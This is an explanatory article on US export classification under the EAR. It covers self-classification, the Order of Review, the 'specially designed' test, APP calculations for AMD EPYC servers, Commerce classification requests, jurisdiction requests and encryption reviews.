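# Self-classification and Commerce classification requests in US export compliance

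## Export classification and who is responsible for it

In US trade law, export classification is the step at which a company decides which entry on a government list, if any, describes an item it wants to export. One entry covers computer chips above a certain processing speed, and others cover machine tools, toxins or encryption software. The company compares the item's functions and measurements with the technical descriptions in these entries. The result is a short code that determines, among other things, the countries for which the company needs a license (the government's permission to export) and the exemptions it can use.

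The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, maintains the list. BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It often calls the items it regulates "dual-use" because they have both commercial and military or weapons-related uses. But the EAR also cover purely commercial goods with no obvious military use, according to BIS's *Introduction To Commerce Department Export Controls*. An "item" can be a physical commodity, software or technology (know-how such as design data). Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also require a license, according to a BIS brochure for exporters. The rules also apply after the first sale, to reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and to transfers within a foreign country.

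### The Commerce Control List and its codes

The list is called the Commerce Control List (CCL), and each entry has a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The code that matters most for AI chips is 3A090, which BIS introduced in October 2022. BIS's *Commerce Control List (CCL) structure*, section 738.2 of the EAR, explains how to read an ECCN.

| Character | Meaning |
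|---|---|
| 3 | Category 3 of the ten on the list (numbered 0 to 9): electronics |
| A | Product group A of five: equipment, assemblies and components. The others are B (test, inspection and production equipment), C (materials), D (software) and E (technology) |
| 0 | Type of control. Codes ending in 000 to 099 sit in the national security band |
| 9 | Helps to separate controls that the United States shares with other countries from those it applies alone |
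| 0 | A running number that tells neighboring entries apart |

The third character of 3A090 is misleading because the entry lists regional stability and anti-terrorism as its reasons for control, not national security. Section 738.2 also does not explain a 9 that follows a 0, although its two examples of purely American controls, 2B991 and 2A290, both have a 9 as the fourth character. So the code only places the product among electronic components, and the exporter has to read the entry to learn more.

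An entry on the CCL has four parts: a heading, the license requirements, the license exceptions (standing permissions to ship without a license if the exporter meets their conditions) and the list of items controlled. The heading of 3A090 reads only "Integrated circuits as follows" and refers to the list of items, which under the CCL's drafting rules makes that list exhaustive. In the text printed in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), paragraph .a covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density is at least 5.92. TPP is the EAR measure of a chip's computing speed, weighted by the bit length of the operation, and performance density is TPP divided by the applicable area of the die in square millimeters. Paragraph .b covers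 a band of less powerful or less dense chips, and paragraph .c covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors use.

An exporter that has classified an item only as "3A090" still needs to determine which paragraph of the entry covers it, because the license requirements differ by paragraph. In the February 2025 text, a chip in paragraph .a needed a license for every country, a chip in .b needed one for certain groups of countries, and memory in .c needed one only for Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5. That group, which includes China, is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo.

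An item that is subject to the EAR but fits no ECCN is labeled EAR99. The regulations call EAR99 a "basket". It has no technical description of its own, so an exporter arrives at it by ruling out everything else. EAR99 items can go to most customers without a license, though BIS's *Classify your item* warns that they may need one for a restricted user, use or destination. The same page distinguishes ECCNs from the tariff and statistical codes used in customs paperwork. The two systems are unrelated, so a company cannot determine a chip's ECCN from its customs code.

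A product's classification can also change when the product hasn't, because BIS revises the CCL. In January 2025 BIS created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of certain AI models (the numbers that a model learns in training). It removed the entry in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### From the code to a license

For many entries, exporters use the Commerce Country Chart to determine whether an item needs a license. The chart lists countries down the side and reasons for control across the top, and an X in a cell means that the shipment needs a license. The EAR contain a practice case, which CustomsMobile reproduces, about a $10,000 item bound for Chad. The item falls in paragraph .a of an invented entry, 2A000. The entry lists national security, nuclear nonproliferation and anti-terrorism as reasons for control,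 but the nuclear reason applies only to paragraph .b, so the exporter can ignore it. The chart has an X for Chad in the relevant national security column and none in the anti-terrorism column. Because a single X is enough, the exporter needs a license unless an exception applies. The exception for low-value shipments doesn't apply because its limit for this entry is $5,000. Another exception, GBS, may apply, and the exporter must check its conditions. The main controls in entry 3A090 use a section of the EAR that names the destinations, rather than the chart.

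Destination is one of five facts that matter under BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*. The others are what the item is, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and other conduct, such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project. The recipient matters partly because exports to foreign parties on BIS's Entity List need a license, often even for EAR99 items. In October 2023, for example, BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* notes that foundries making chips for these companies would need a license before sending them the product. A September 2025 rule would extend such controls to affiliates of certain listed parties, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026)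 keeps it suspended through January 10, 2027.

Take an American data-center chip with a TPP of 5,000, which puts it in 3A090.a, and the law after BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. (The rule speaks of "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier ones had "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the term. On the CCL the letters SI also stand for "Significant Items", an unrelated reason for control.)

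Germany as a destination does not trigger a license requirement, because the November rule rescinded the worldwide one. BIS added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that do trigger one, because it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted from there to buyers who could not get them directly.

The buyer's ownership can reverse either answer. If the buyer in Malaysia belongs to a company headquartered in the United States, the new requirement does not apply, provided the exporter files certain reports. If the buyer in Germany belongs to a Chinese company, the exporter needs a license.

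The way a chip will be used can also trigger a license requirement. Suppose the German buyer is German-owned and runs a data center, and the exporter knows it will rent out computing power to a company headquartered in China. The export then requires a license if the rented power exceeds a combined TPP of 12 million, the threshold Morrison Foerster gives. For this chip, that means more than 2,400 units. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers.

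Suppose that an engineer misplaces a decimal point and records the TPP as 500. The chip then appears to fall outside 3A090. The requirement for Malaysia, the rule on Chinese parent companies and the data-center rule all attach to 3A090 and its related entries, so none of them appears to apply. The exporter may know the destination, the buyer's ownership and the intended use and still ship without the license it needs. Embargoes and denial orders (orders that bar named persons from dealing in US exports) apply to EAR99 items as much as to listed ones, according to BIS's *Steps regarding the ten general prohibitions*, and so do most of the rules on end users and end uses. A company that screens its customers would therefore still catch a buyer on the Entity List, but it would miss the rules that depend on what the chip can do, which are most of the rules that matter in advanced computing.

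A company can also classify a product under an entry that is too strict. This breaks no rule, but the company may wait for licenses it does not need or turn away customers it could have served.

### Jurisdiction, classification and license requirement

People who deal with export rules only now and then tend to run three questions together.

The first step is to determine whether the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to the item. They do not apply to items that another federal agency exclusively controls, such as the State Department for many arms, or to most published technology and software. The EAR cover some foreign-made goods that contain US parts or are made using US technology.

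Classification asks which ECCN, down to the paragraph, describes the item, or whether it is EAR99.

Whether an item needs a license depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its use. If it needs one, the exporter checks whether a license exception applies.

EAR99 products are subject to the EAR, including embargoes and the Entity List, though people often take the label to mean "outside the EAR". A seller has no duties under the EAR only if the product is actually outside them. Another common mistake is to assume that every product with an ECCN needs a license. The chip in the example has one of the most closely watched codes on the CCL and can still go to an ordinary German buyer without a license, while an office chair, presumably EAR99, would generally need one for Cuba.

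Under section 748.3 of the EAR, a classification that BIS issues at a company's request is not a government finding that the product is subject to the EAR. The company should have settled that question before making the request. In principle, it could hold a BIS letter assigning an ECCN to a product that belongs under the State Department's arms rules.

### Who answers for the code

Section 732.3(b) of the EAR makes the exporter, reexporter or transferor responsible for classifying its items correctly, and lets it do so "on your own without BIS assistance". BIS does not normally approve the classification beforehand and may never see the reasoning behind it. BIS says that a wrong classification "does not relieve the person of the obligation to obtain a license". If an engineer misplaces a decimal point and the company classifies a 3A090.a chip under another code, the chip still belongs in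 3A090.a, and the company can face penalties for shipping it without the required license.

The section covers failing to classify an item correctly and failing to "have classified" it correctly. The second phrase most naturally refers to a company that left the job to somebody else. On that reading, a company remains responsible even if it hires a consultant or copies a supplier's code. The section also names reexporters and transferors, so a German distributor that sends the chip on to Brazil must classify it correctly for its own shipment, whatever the American seller wrote on the invoice. BIS's *Exporter's Responsibility*, a 2009 guidance page, similarly held a company that ships with neither a license nor a license exception responsible for determining that "No License Required" was the right designation or that the transaction was outside the EAR.

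The rules leave much of the work of classification to the seller, probably in part because of the volume of exports. Only a relatively small percentage of US exports need a license from BIS, according to a page on its website archived in 2020, so if BIS had to classify every product before shipment, it would spend most of its time on goods it had no wish to stop. The manufacturer also knows the product better than any official. The weakness of this system is that the company deciding whether a control applies often loses a sale if it does. The main check on this is liability for a wrong classification, together with the exporter's right under section 732.3(b) to request a classification from BIS, which BIS has a duty to provide.

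The rules limit self-classification for some products. Some encryption products qualify for the encryption license exception only after the company submits a classification request to BIS. Foundries that make advanced chips for other firms must presume that a chip falls under 3A090.a, and they can overcome that presumption only in specified ways.

According to BIS, everyone else can get an ECCN in three ways: get it from the manufacturer, work it out themselves, or ask BIS for an official classification. BIS advises exporters who take the manufacturer's code to check it against the current CCL, because ECCNs change over time.

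## How an exporter classifies its own product

An exporter that classifies its own product follows six steps in a fixed order, set out in BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 774—Commerce Control List Order of Review*. The order matters because some entries take precedence over others.

### The Order of Review

Before classifying a product, the exporter determines which agency has jurisdiction over it, usually by checking the State Department's US Munitions List of weapons and other defense articles. If that list describes the item, even in a catch-all paragraph, the exporter does not need to check the Commerce Control List (CCL). Roy (2021), in *Trouble with Export Product Classification?*, also names the Energy Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Patent and Trademark Office as agencies to rule out.

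In steps 1 and 2, the exporter uses the item's general characteristics to find the likely category and product group. For a server, these are Category 4 (computers) and group A (equipment).

In steps 3 and 4, the exporter checks two families of entries that override the rest of the CCL. The "600 series" covers military items, many of them once under the State Department's rules. Its ECCNs, such as 9A610 for military aircraft, have a 6 as the third character. The 9x515 entries cover spacecraft, related items and some radiation-hardened chips. In step 3 the exporter looks for a paragraph in these families that names the item. In step 4 it looks for a catch-all paragraph, usually .x, that covers unnamed parts "specially designed" for the products in the entry. For example, 9A610.x can cover a bracket for a military aircraft even if no paragraph mentions that bracket.

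In step 5, the exporter checks the other entries by reading through the product group from the beginning and comparing the item with every parameter. For example, ECCN 2A226 covers valves that have a nominal size of at least 5 millimeters, have a bellows seal, and are made entirely of, or lined with, aluminum, aluminum alloy, nickel, or an alloy with more than 60 percent nickel. A 4-millimeter valve falls outside the entry even if it has the right seal and metal. A larger valve made of an alloy with 55 percent nickel also falls outside it, so the exporter needs the material specification as well as the drawing.

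Under step 6, an item is EAR99 if no ECCN in any category describes it. Step 5 refers to one product group, but an exporter that has read only the most obvious category still has to check the others before choosing EAR99. A note in BIS's *Category 4* (2012), an older edition of the computer chapter, also required exporters to check computers with telecommunications or local-network functions against Category 5.

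### The "specially designed" test

Since October 2013, the EAR have given "specially designed" a technical meaning, whereas in ordinary English the phrase suggests that only the designer's purpose counts. In BIS's definition, in Part 772, paragraph (a) describes the items covered and paragraph (b) excludes some of them. An exporter applies the definition only where the ECCN paragraph it is reading uses the term.

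Paragraph (a)(1) catches an item if development gave it properties that are "peculiarly responsible" for its meeting or exceeding what the entry specifies, such as a performance level or function. BIS illustrates this with ECCN 1A007, which covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. A garage door opener sends an encoded signal that somebody could use to trigger a charge, but it is not specially designed for the purposes of 1A007 because its range is short and its encoding is simpler than detonation equipment usually requires. A device with a longer range, encoding that resists interference and signals specific to blasting caps would be specially designed. According to BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014), (a)(1) is the whole test for complete products and materials.

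Paragraph (a)(2) also catches any part, component, accessory, attachment or software "for use in or with" a product described on the CCL or the Munitions List, even if it has no special properties. On its own, this paragraph would put the screws of a fighter jet under export control, so paragraph (b) releases any part that meets at least one of six conditions.

| Release | Parts it lets go | What the exporter needs |
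|---|---|---|
| (b)(1) | Parts that the government has already placed in EAR99 or in an ECCN paragraph without a "specially designed" test | The State Department's answer to a commodity jurisdiction request (which asks whether its arms rules cover an item), or a BIS classification that other agencies have cleared |
| (b)(2) | Screws, bolts, washers, springs, wire, solder and other hardware on a short list, whatever their form or fit | Proof that the part is one of the types on the list |
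| (b)(3) | Parts with the same function and performance, and the same or "equivalent" form and fit, as a part of a lightly controlled product that is or was in production | Evidence of that use and of the match. The reason for the original design is irrelevant |
| (b)(4) | Parts developed for both controlled and lightly controlled products | Documents from the time of development |
| (b)(5) | General-purpose parts, developed with no particular product or type of product in mind | Documents from the time of development |
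| (b)(6) | Parts developed for EAR99 products alone, or for EAR99 products together with products under anti-terrorism controls only | Documents from the time of development |

"Lightly controlled" here means that the product is EAR99 or that its ECCN lists anti-terrorism as the only reason for control. For this test, BIS counts 3A991 (electronics), 4A994 (computers) and most of 5A992 as anti-terrorism-only, but not 5A992.z, which covers items that also meet the advanced computing criteria. A part's use in a 5A992 product can therefore help to release it unless that product falls under 5A992.z, as some servers do.

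The documents for the last three releases can be concept designs, marketing plans, declarations in patent applications, or contracts. An exporter without such documents cannot use these releases, even if the part is obviously useful for many purposes. According to BIS, the first customer and the largest market don't matter, because the test is what the developer knew during development. For a twenty-year-old component whose files are lost, the production release, (b)(3), is often the most promising.

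A fuel pump shows how narrow that release can be. The pump is used in a civil aircraft that is in production and classified in an entry controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. The manufacturer then modifies the pump for a military aircraft, so 9A610.x could cover it. If the manufacturer changed the shape solely to make the pump fit the available space, BIS treats the two versions as equivalent, and the military version is released. If the manufacturer also used stronger materials so that the pump works at a higher pressure, the military version is not released.

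A harder case falls between these two. Suppose the military version has a new bracket and a housing made of a cheaper alloy, but performs identically in flow, pressure and durability. The definition treats material as part of an item's form, and a changed form counts as equivalent only if fit was the sole reason for the change. Read literally, the rule keeps this pump under military controls because of the cheaper alloy. The manufacturer could try to rely on (b)(4), if it has records showing that it developed this version for both aircraft, or ask BIS to confirm that the pump is not specially designed.

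If a pump falls outside 9A610.x, the exporter must still go through step 5 and may have to apply the test again to another entry. BIS counts up to three rounds: one for the Munitions List, one for the 600 series and one for the rest of the CCL. The first uses the State Department's own definition, which has a similar set of releases. A part released in one round may still be caught in the next. For example, the production release does not apply to a gasket used only in tractors in 9A990, an entry controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. The gasket is released if it is also used in pick-up trucks in production, which are EAR99.

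A few entries use "specially designed" to exclude parts for uncontrolled products. For those entries, the exporter applies only paragraph (a), because applying the releases as well would put harmless parts back under control.

### A worked example: a server with EPYC processors

The classification of many computers depends on their Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which measures how fast a computer can add and multiply floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. ECCN 4A003.b covers digital computers above a certain APP, expressed in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. The advanced computing entries use a separate measure, TPP. The American chipmaker AMD (2026) published APP values for its EPYC server processors in April 2026.

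BIS's *Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives the formula:

APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

Each term stands for one processor, and the guide counts every core of a chip as a processor. R is the core's peak calculating rate, which is the number of 64-bit additions and multiplications per clock cycle times the clock frequency. The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors, a type found in some supercomputers, and 0.3 for all other processors. A vector processor needs, among other things, at least eight registers that each hold 64 numbers. Each EPYC register holds at most eight 64-bit numbers, so the weight is 0.3.

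The EPYC 9654 has 96 cores, a maximum clock frequency of 3.7 gigahertz, and 16 operations per core per cycle.

- Rate of one core: 16 × 3.7 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0592 teraflops
- Weighted rate of one core: 0.0592 × 0.3 = 0.01776 WT
- APP of the processor: 0.01776 × 96 = 1.705 WT

This matches AMD's figure. The maximum frequency is correct because the formula requires the highest rate theoretically possible. With the chip's base frequency of 2.4 gigahertz, the result would be 1.106 WT, about a third too low.

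A server with two of these processors has an APP of 3.41 WT, about 5 percent of the 70 WT that a computer must exceed to meet the threshold in 4A003.b. BIS's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised that threshold from 29 WT on March 14, 2023. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate their control lists, made the change partly because commercial servers with 32 processor sockets were approaching the old threshold. In December 2012 the threshold was 3.0 WT, and the same two-processor server would have exceeded it. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 processors, one of the examples in the 2006 guide, has an APP of 1.597 WT, less than that of a single EPYC 9654.

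Deciding what counts as one computer is often harder. According to BIS, an exporter does not add together the APP of machines linked by industry-standard networks such as Ethernet or InfiniBand, and the cluster has the APP of its fastest machine. The exporter does add the values together if a proprietary high-performance network links the machines. Twenty-one of the two-processor servers therefore have an APP of 3.41 WT on Ethernet but 71.61 WT on such a proprietary network, where they fall under 4A003.b. With the newer EPYC 9965 processor, which AMD lists at 5.391 WT, seven two-processor servers on that kind of network would be enough.

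A stand-alone server below the threshold is still not EAR99. If no other paragraph of 4A003 describes it, the exporter next checks 4A994. According to *Classification Details*, an online summary of CCL entries, 4A994 covers computers outside 4A001 and 4A003 and is controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. The exporter also has to check the advanced computing entries and, if the server encrypts data, the encryption entries in Category 5.

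### Who does the work and what they write down

The Order of Review does not specify which department should classify the product, and no single department is likely to have all the evidence. Engineers know the clock frequency, the alloy and the reason for a design change. Marketing and legal staff have the plans, patent filings and contracts that the development releases depend on. A compliance officer knows how to read the entries but may not notice that a brochure gives the base frequency instead of the maximum. A sensible arrangement is for an engineer to supply and sign the measurements and for the compliance officer to decide on the code. Sales staff should not make the final decision, because an unfavorable classification may lose them an order.

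A company can record its classification in the format that BIS requires for a classification request. The applicant recommends an ECCN, explains the choice using the technical parameters in the entry, and attaches specifications. If it cannot settle on a code, it describes the ambiguities. For the EPYC server, one or two pages would be enough to record the exact configuration, the source of each input, the calculation, the threshold, the date of the CCL text, the other entries considered and why the company rejected each, and the names of the people responsible. The calculation is also useful later because license applications for Category 4 computers must generally state the APP, according to the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile.

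A company that relies on one of the development releases should keep the supporting development documents for as long as it exports the part. If it discards them with old project files, it may lose the release even though the part and the facts haven't changed.

### When to classify again

An exporter calculates APP for the computer as shipped. Some manufacturers sell machines that they can speed up later for a fee, and BIS expects a new calculation when they do. Firmware can have a similar effect. AMD warns that firmware upgrades and new component or motherboard versions, among other things, may make its published information inaccurate.

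A new configuration also calls for a new classification. Adding processors raises the APP, as does adding accelerator cards that can perform 64-bit floating-point arithmetic and contribute results to the programs the computer runs. Under BIS's definition of technology, modifying the design of an existing item creates a new item. For the production release, a product stays "in production" while its manufacturer improves its reliability or cuts its cost, but a new version with a different basic performance is back "in development" until its own production begins.

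A change in the regulations can alter a product's classification even when the product stays the same. A computer with an APP of 40 WT was in 4A003.b on March 13, 2023, and outside it a day later. Exporters can have little notice of such changes. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS filed the November 2026 rule on advanced semiconductors for public inspection on November 16, and it took effect on November 19. A company with a large catalog can hardly review every product file in three days, but if it has stored the measurements behind each code in a searchable form, it can at least identify the products near a new or amended threshold.

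### Relying on the manufacturer's code

Many resellers skip most of this work and copy the manufacturer's published ECCN, with good reason. A distributor may carry thousands of products and have no way to measure them. It also usually lacks the development history, and BIS says that a company without knowledge of that history cannot use the development releases. The manufacturer may be the only company that can show that a part is not specially designed.

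Companies that build products from other firms' chips have the same problem. In *What is the APP*, a question on a Texas Instruments support forum, Ito asked for the APP of one of the company's processors. The respondent believed that the core itself could not do floating-point arithmetic, although its design allowed for an additional unit. This answer helps a customer only if someone then checks whether the chip has that unit.

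Published figures can also be wrong. AMD's table for the older EPYC 7002 series lists an APP of 0.5146 WT for the 64-core 7742 and 1.0445 WT for the 16-core 7302. With their maximum frequencies of 3.4 and 3.3 gigahertz and 16 operations per cycle, the formula gives 1.0445 WT for the 7742 and 0.2534 WT for the 7302. Some of the values are probably in the wrong rows. The mistake is unlikely to change a classification because the threshold is 70 WT, but a reseller that copied the 7742 figure would have about half the correct value. AMD does not warrant that the calculations are accurate and disclaims liability for losses from their use.

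A code can be correct but belong to a different product from the one being exported. AMD's figures describe processors, but a company that exports servers has to classify the server. If a reseller buys a bare server and installs accelerator cards, it can't rely on the manufacturer's code for the bare machine. A code can also be out of date. A data sheet for an AI chip from the summer of 2022 cannot show 3A090, because BIS created that entry in October.

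Because the reseller remains responsible for its own shipments, it should ask the manufacturer for the full ECCN down to the paragraph, the date of the classification and the measurements behind it. It can then match the part number and configuration to the goods in its warehouse and read the current entry on the Commerce Control List. This takes minutes for a simple cable but may require an engineer for a server with accelerators. If the manufacturer refuses to share its measurements, the reseller cannot check the classification.

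## Asking Commerce for a classification

An exporter that cannot determine a product's code, or wants an official one, can file a classification request with BIS under section 748.3(b) of the EAR. Exporters often call both the request and the answer a CCATS, after the Commodity Classification Automated Tracking System, which assigns each answer a number. The request is optional for most products, but some encryption items require one.

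### From the form to the answer

The company files online through SNAP-R, the portal also used for license applications, unless it has special authorization to file on paper. Under section 748.3, it gives BIS its contact details, the model number and manufacturer of each item, a recommended ECCN and the reasons for recommending it. It need not name a buyer, a destination or a price, because the answer concerns only the product. The company also certifies what it files. According to BIS's *General provisions*, the certifications on the form are part of the EAR, so a company can violate the regulations by making a false statement in a request, even if it never ships anything.

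For example, an applicant asking about the server with two EPYC 9654 processors could recommend 4A994 and include the APP calculation to show that the server is far below the threshold in 4A003.b. The applicant would then explain why the other paragraphs of 4A003, the advanced computing entries and the encryption entries do not cover the server.

The applicant attaches data sheets and specifications as PDF files. In its filing guidelines, BIS warns that brochures and pictures do not replace the measurements, because companies often write sales literature for other purposes and may leave out a parameter that the entry depends on. If a value is missing, BIS asks for it and cannot finish the review until the applicant replies.

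A request can cover up to six items. The applicant enters each one separately, with its own model number and recommended code. BIS can allow more if the applicant shows how the items are related, but without prior written approval it leaves the seventh and later items unclassified. A server maker may sell one machine in dozens of configurations, so it will usually have to choose a few. It could reasonably ask about the most powerful configuration and, if BIS finds that it falls below the thresholds, classify the weaker ones itself on the same reasoning.

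Applicants also commonly make more basic mistakes, such as giving an incomplete part number or omitting the number of an earlier BIS determination on a related product, even though that number would speed up the review. A company asking about technology, such as production drawings, may forget to describe the hardware the drawings are for, although the classification of most technology depends on that hardware. Torres Law's *Preparing Successful Commodity Jurisdictions and CCATS Requests* (2021), a set of training slides from a trade law firm, also lists incorrect technical details and failure to answer the questions that BIS posts in SNAP-R.

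BIS estimated in *The Jurisdictional Scope of Commodity Classification Determinations and Advisory Opinions* (2010) that preparing and submitting the form takes 58 minutes. Most of the effort goes into measuring the product and reading the entries, which a careful company would have done anyway to self-classify the product.

If the request is complete, BIS gives each item an ECCN, including the relevant paragraph if the entry has paragraphs, or designates it EAR99.

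### Response times

Section 750.2 of the EAR, BIS's *Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions* (1996), gives BIS 14 calendar days from receipt to answer a classification request. But Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump* reports an average response time of 59.8 days for one earlier fiscal year, more than four times the limit and up from 52 days the year before. The number of requests rose from 3,128 to 3,317 over the same period. At six items per request, BIS would have classified about 20,000 items at most in the later year, not counting any requests it allowed to exceed six items.

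Section 750.2 provides no remedy if BIS misses the deadline. The company cannot treat silence as agreement with its recommended code, and it remains responsible for the classification of anything it ships in the meantime.

The main text of BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* reports about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, with an average processing time of 62 days, but gives neither figure for classification requests. The same licensing officers handle both, according to *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. A company would therefore do better to plan for two months than for two weeks, though this is an inference from old figures and a different kind of application.

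The wait for a classification may well have grown. A July 2026 letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), put the average time for a license application at 38 days in 2023 and 62 in 2025. It attributed major delays partly to the loss of roughly 20 percent of the Commerce Department's staff. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) also reports slower processing and names staff turnover and the 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 among the causes. During an earlier shutdown that ended in January 2019, BIS put classification requests and encryption reviews on hold, according to FreightWaves' *Patience tried by export license backlog*.

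IAPS proposes that BIS test whether large language models could do part of this work. It put some sample questions to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which identified an Nvidia accelerator board from a picture alone and a controlled ASML lithography machine from its name. In one case, though, the question contained a hint, because it described the item using the same thresholds as the control list entry. IAPS argues that having officials check the model's answers would save no labor, since checking a classification takes as much effort as making one. That seems too strong, because BIS requires applicants to recommend a classification and give reasons, presumably because checking a proposed code against stated measurements is quicker than searching the whole list. A more serious problem, which IAPS also raises, is that the items in classification requests tend to be rarer or more ambiguous than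 ordinary exports, so good results on simple examples are weak evidence that a model could classify them.

### What a determination settles

Commerce's determination establishes which ECCN, if any, describes the item. No other US agency has the authority to decide this. Torres Law calls the result binding, though not on the State Department.

Commerce's answer applies only to the product in the request and is based on the Commerce Control List at the time. The company needs a new classification if the product's configuration changes or Commerce amends the relevant entry. The answer also does not determine whether a particular shipment needs a license, but the company can ask for an advisory opinion on that.

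A determination also does not establish that the item is under Commerce's jurisdiction, which the EAR give BIS no power to decide. BIS wrote this limit on determinations into the regulations on August 2, 2010, and said it was clarifying a long-standing principle that also applied to determinations it had already issued. It said it would begin printing a reminder on every determination that the code applies to the items only "if they are subject to the EAR". A company may not cite the determination, or its CCATS number, as evidence that the government has decided that a product is subject to the EAR.

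The regulations are not quite consistent on this point. Under section 750.2, which BIS last amended in 2007, the answer to a classification request includes whether the item is subject to the EAR. A company would be unwise to rely on that wording, because the 2010 language is later and more specific. BIS also put the 2010 language in two other sections of the EAR and on the determinations themselves.

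An applicant must show in its request that the product is subject to the EAR, because BIS does not classify products under another agency's jurisdiction. For a foreign-made product outside the United States, this can mean explaining how much US content it has or which US technology its maker used. Even if BIS accepts the explanation and issues a code, the code does not establish that the product is subject to the EAR.

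### Commodity jurisdiction requests

A company that wants an official answer on jurisdiction files a commodity jurisdiction request with the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls. The directorate administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover items on the US Munitions List.

| | Classification request | Commodity jurisdiction request |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | BIS | Directorate of Defense Trade Controls |
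| Question | Which ECCN, if any, describes the item? | Do the State Department's arms rules cover the item? |
| Form | SNAP-R, normally up to six items | Form DS-4076 |
| Evidence | Measurements that correspond to the parameters in an entry | Specifications, together with the product's design history, uses and sales |
| Next step | Determine whether the shipment needs a license | If the answer is no and the EAR apply, find the ECCN |

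The evidence for a jurisdiction request is broader partly because, under the arms rules, it also matters whether an article gives a critical military or intelligence advantage. Torres Law recommends a cover letter that explains how the company developed the product, what it can and cannot do, and why stricter classifications should not apply. The firm also warns against marketing hyperbole. For instance, a brochure that advertises an ordinary sensor as "battlefield grade" could undermine a claim that the company designed it for factories.

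A company can file without registering with the State Department, and it can ask for reconsideration if it loses. It can also apply for a State Department license before it gets an answer, according to *New DDTC AES Data Element and Response Message*, a Census Bureau bulletin for exporters.

If a company has real doubts about which department has jurisdiction over an item, it should ask the State Department first. A company that wrongly treats a military item as a Commerce item may ship it without the State Department license it needs, and a BIS determination would not protect it. The opposite mistake mainly creates unnecessary paperwork, though Torres Law notes that it could also lead to BIS penalties. If the State Department decides that the EAR apply, the company can include the decision number in its classification request.

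### The special track for "specially designed" parts

The fuel pump's cheaper alloy keeps it from qualifying for the production release, but since 2013 section 748.3(e) has let the manufacturer ask the government to treat such a change as insignificant.

The request has two conditions. The part must qualify for the production release when reviewers disregard its minor changes in form or fit, and it must have the same performance capabilities as a part that already qualifies. The pump with the cheaper alloy may meet both conditions, but the version built for a higher pressure fails the one on performance. Torres Law gives the similar example of a minor part for the F-16 fighter that closely resembles a part for a commercial aircraft.

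The applicant has to describe every change and explain why it matters little to the performance of the military aircraft. Commerce, State and Defense then review the request together, and all three must agree before BIS can confirm that the part is not specially designed. They consider how small the changes are, what the part contributes to the aircraft's performance, how much it has in common with the civil version, and US commitments to other countries under shared control lists. They can also take national security and foreign policy into account, so they can turn down a request even if the part meets both technical conditions.

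If the departments agree, BIS issues a new classification, either EAR99 or an ECCN paragraph that does not use "specially designed". The interagency approval also satisfies release (b)(1) in the definition, so the manufacturer no longer has to rely on the production release. If they do not agree, the part stays in a catch-all paragraph and BIS tells the applicant which one. BIS expects to ask follow-up questions in most cases, and it can return the request without action if the applicant supplied too little information or answered too late.

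This track is open only to parts that the definition already catches, so a manufacturer that files in effect accepts that its pump is controlled unless three departments agree otherwise. A manufacturer with a good argument that its part qualifies for the production release as it stands is better off making that argument in an ordinary request or classifying the part itself. Applicants also shouldn't count on an answer in 14 days, since BIS last amended that deadline six years before it created the track. Although the State Department takes part in the review, the determination is not evidence that the part is subject to the EAR.

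### Encryption

Exporters send many encryption products abroad under License Exception ENC, in section 740.17 of the EAR. How much the exporter can decide alone depends on which paragraph of that section covers the product.

| Paragraph | Typical products | Before relying on the exception | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b)(1) | Products outside the other two paragraphs, such as business software with standard encryption | The company classifies the product itself | A yearly self-classification report for many products |
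| (b)(2) | High-capacity network equipment, unpublished encryption source code | The company files a 30-day classification request | Sales reports twice a year |
| (b)(3) | Many encryption chips and cryptographic libraries not sold on the mass market, products with non-standard cryptography | The company files a 30-day classification request | Sales reports twice a year for some products, such as digital forensics tools |

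The yearly report is due by February 1 and lists the products that the company classified itself during the previous calendar year. Since 2021, companies have not had to file it for most mass-market products.

The 30-day request uses the same online system as an ordinary classification request but requires more information. Under BIS's *Technical Questionnaire for Encryption and Other "Information Security" Items*, the applicant must describe the product in non-technical language, supply data sheets and identify any earlier classifications. The applicant must also describe the encryption, including its algorithms and key lengths. The Encryption Request Coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the National Security Agency is based, also reviews the request.

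With these requests, unlike ordinary ones, the company can proceed without a reply from BIS. It may use the exception if BIS has not objected within 30 days of registering a complete request. It can export to most customers in close allied countries as soon as it has filed.

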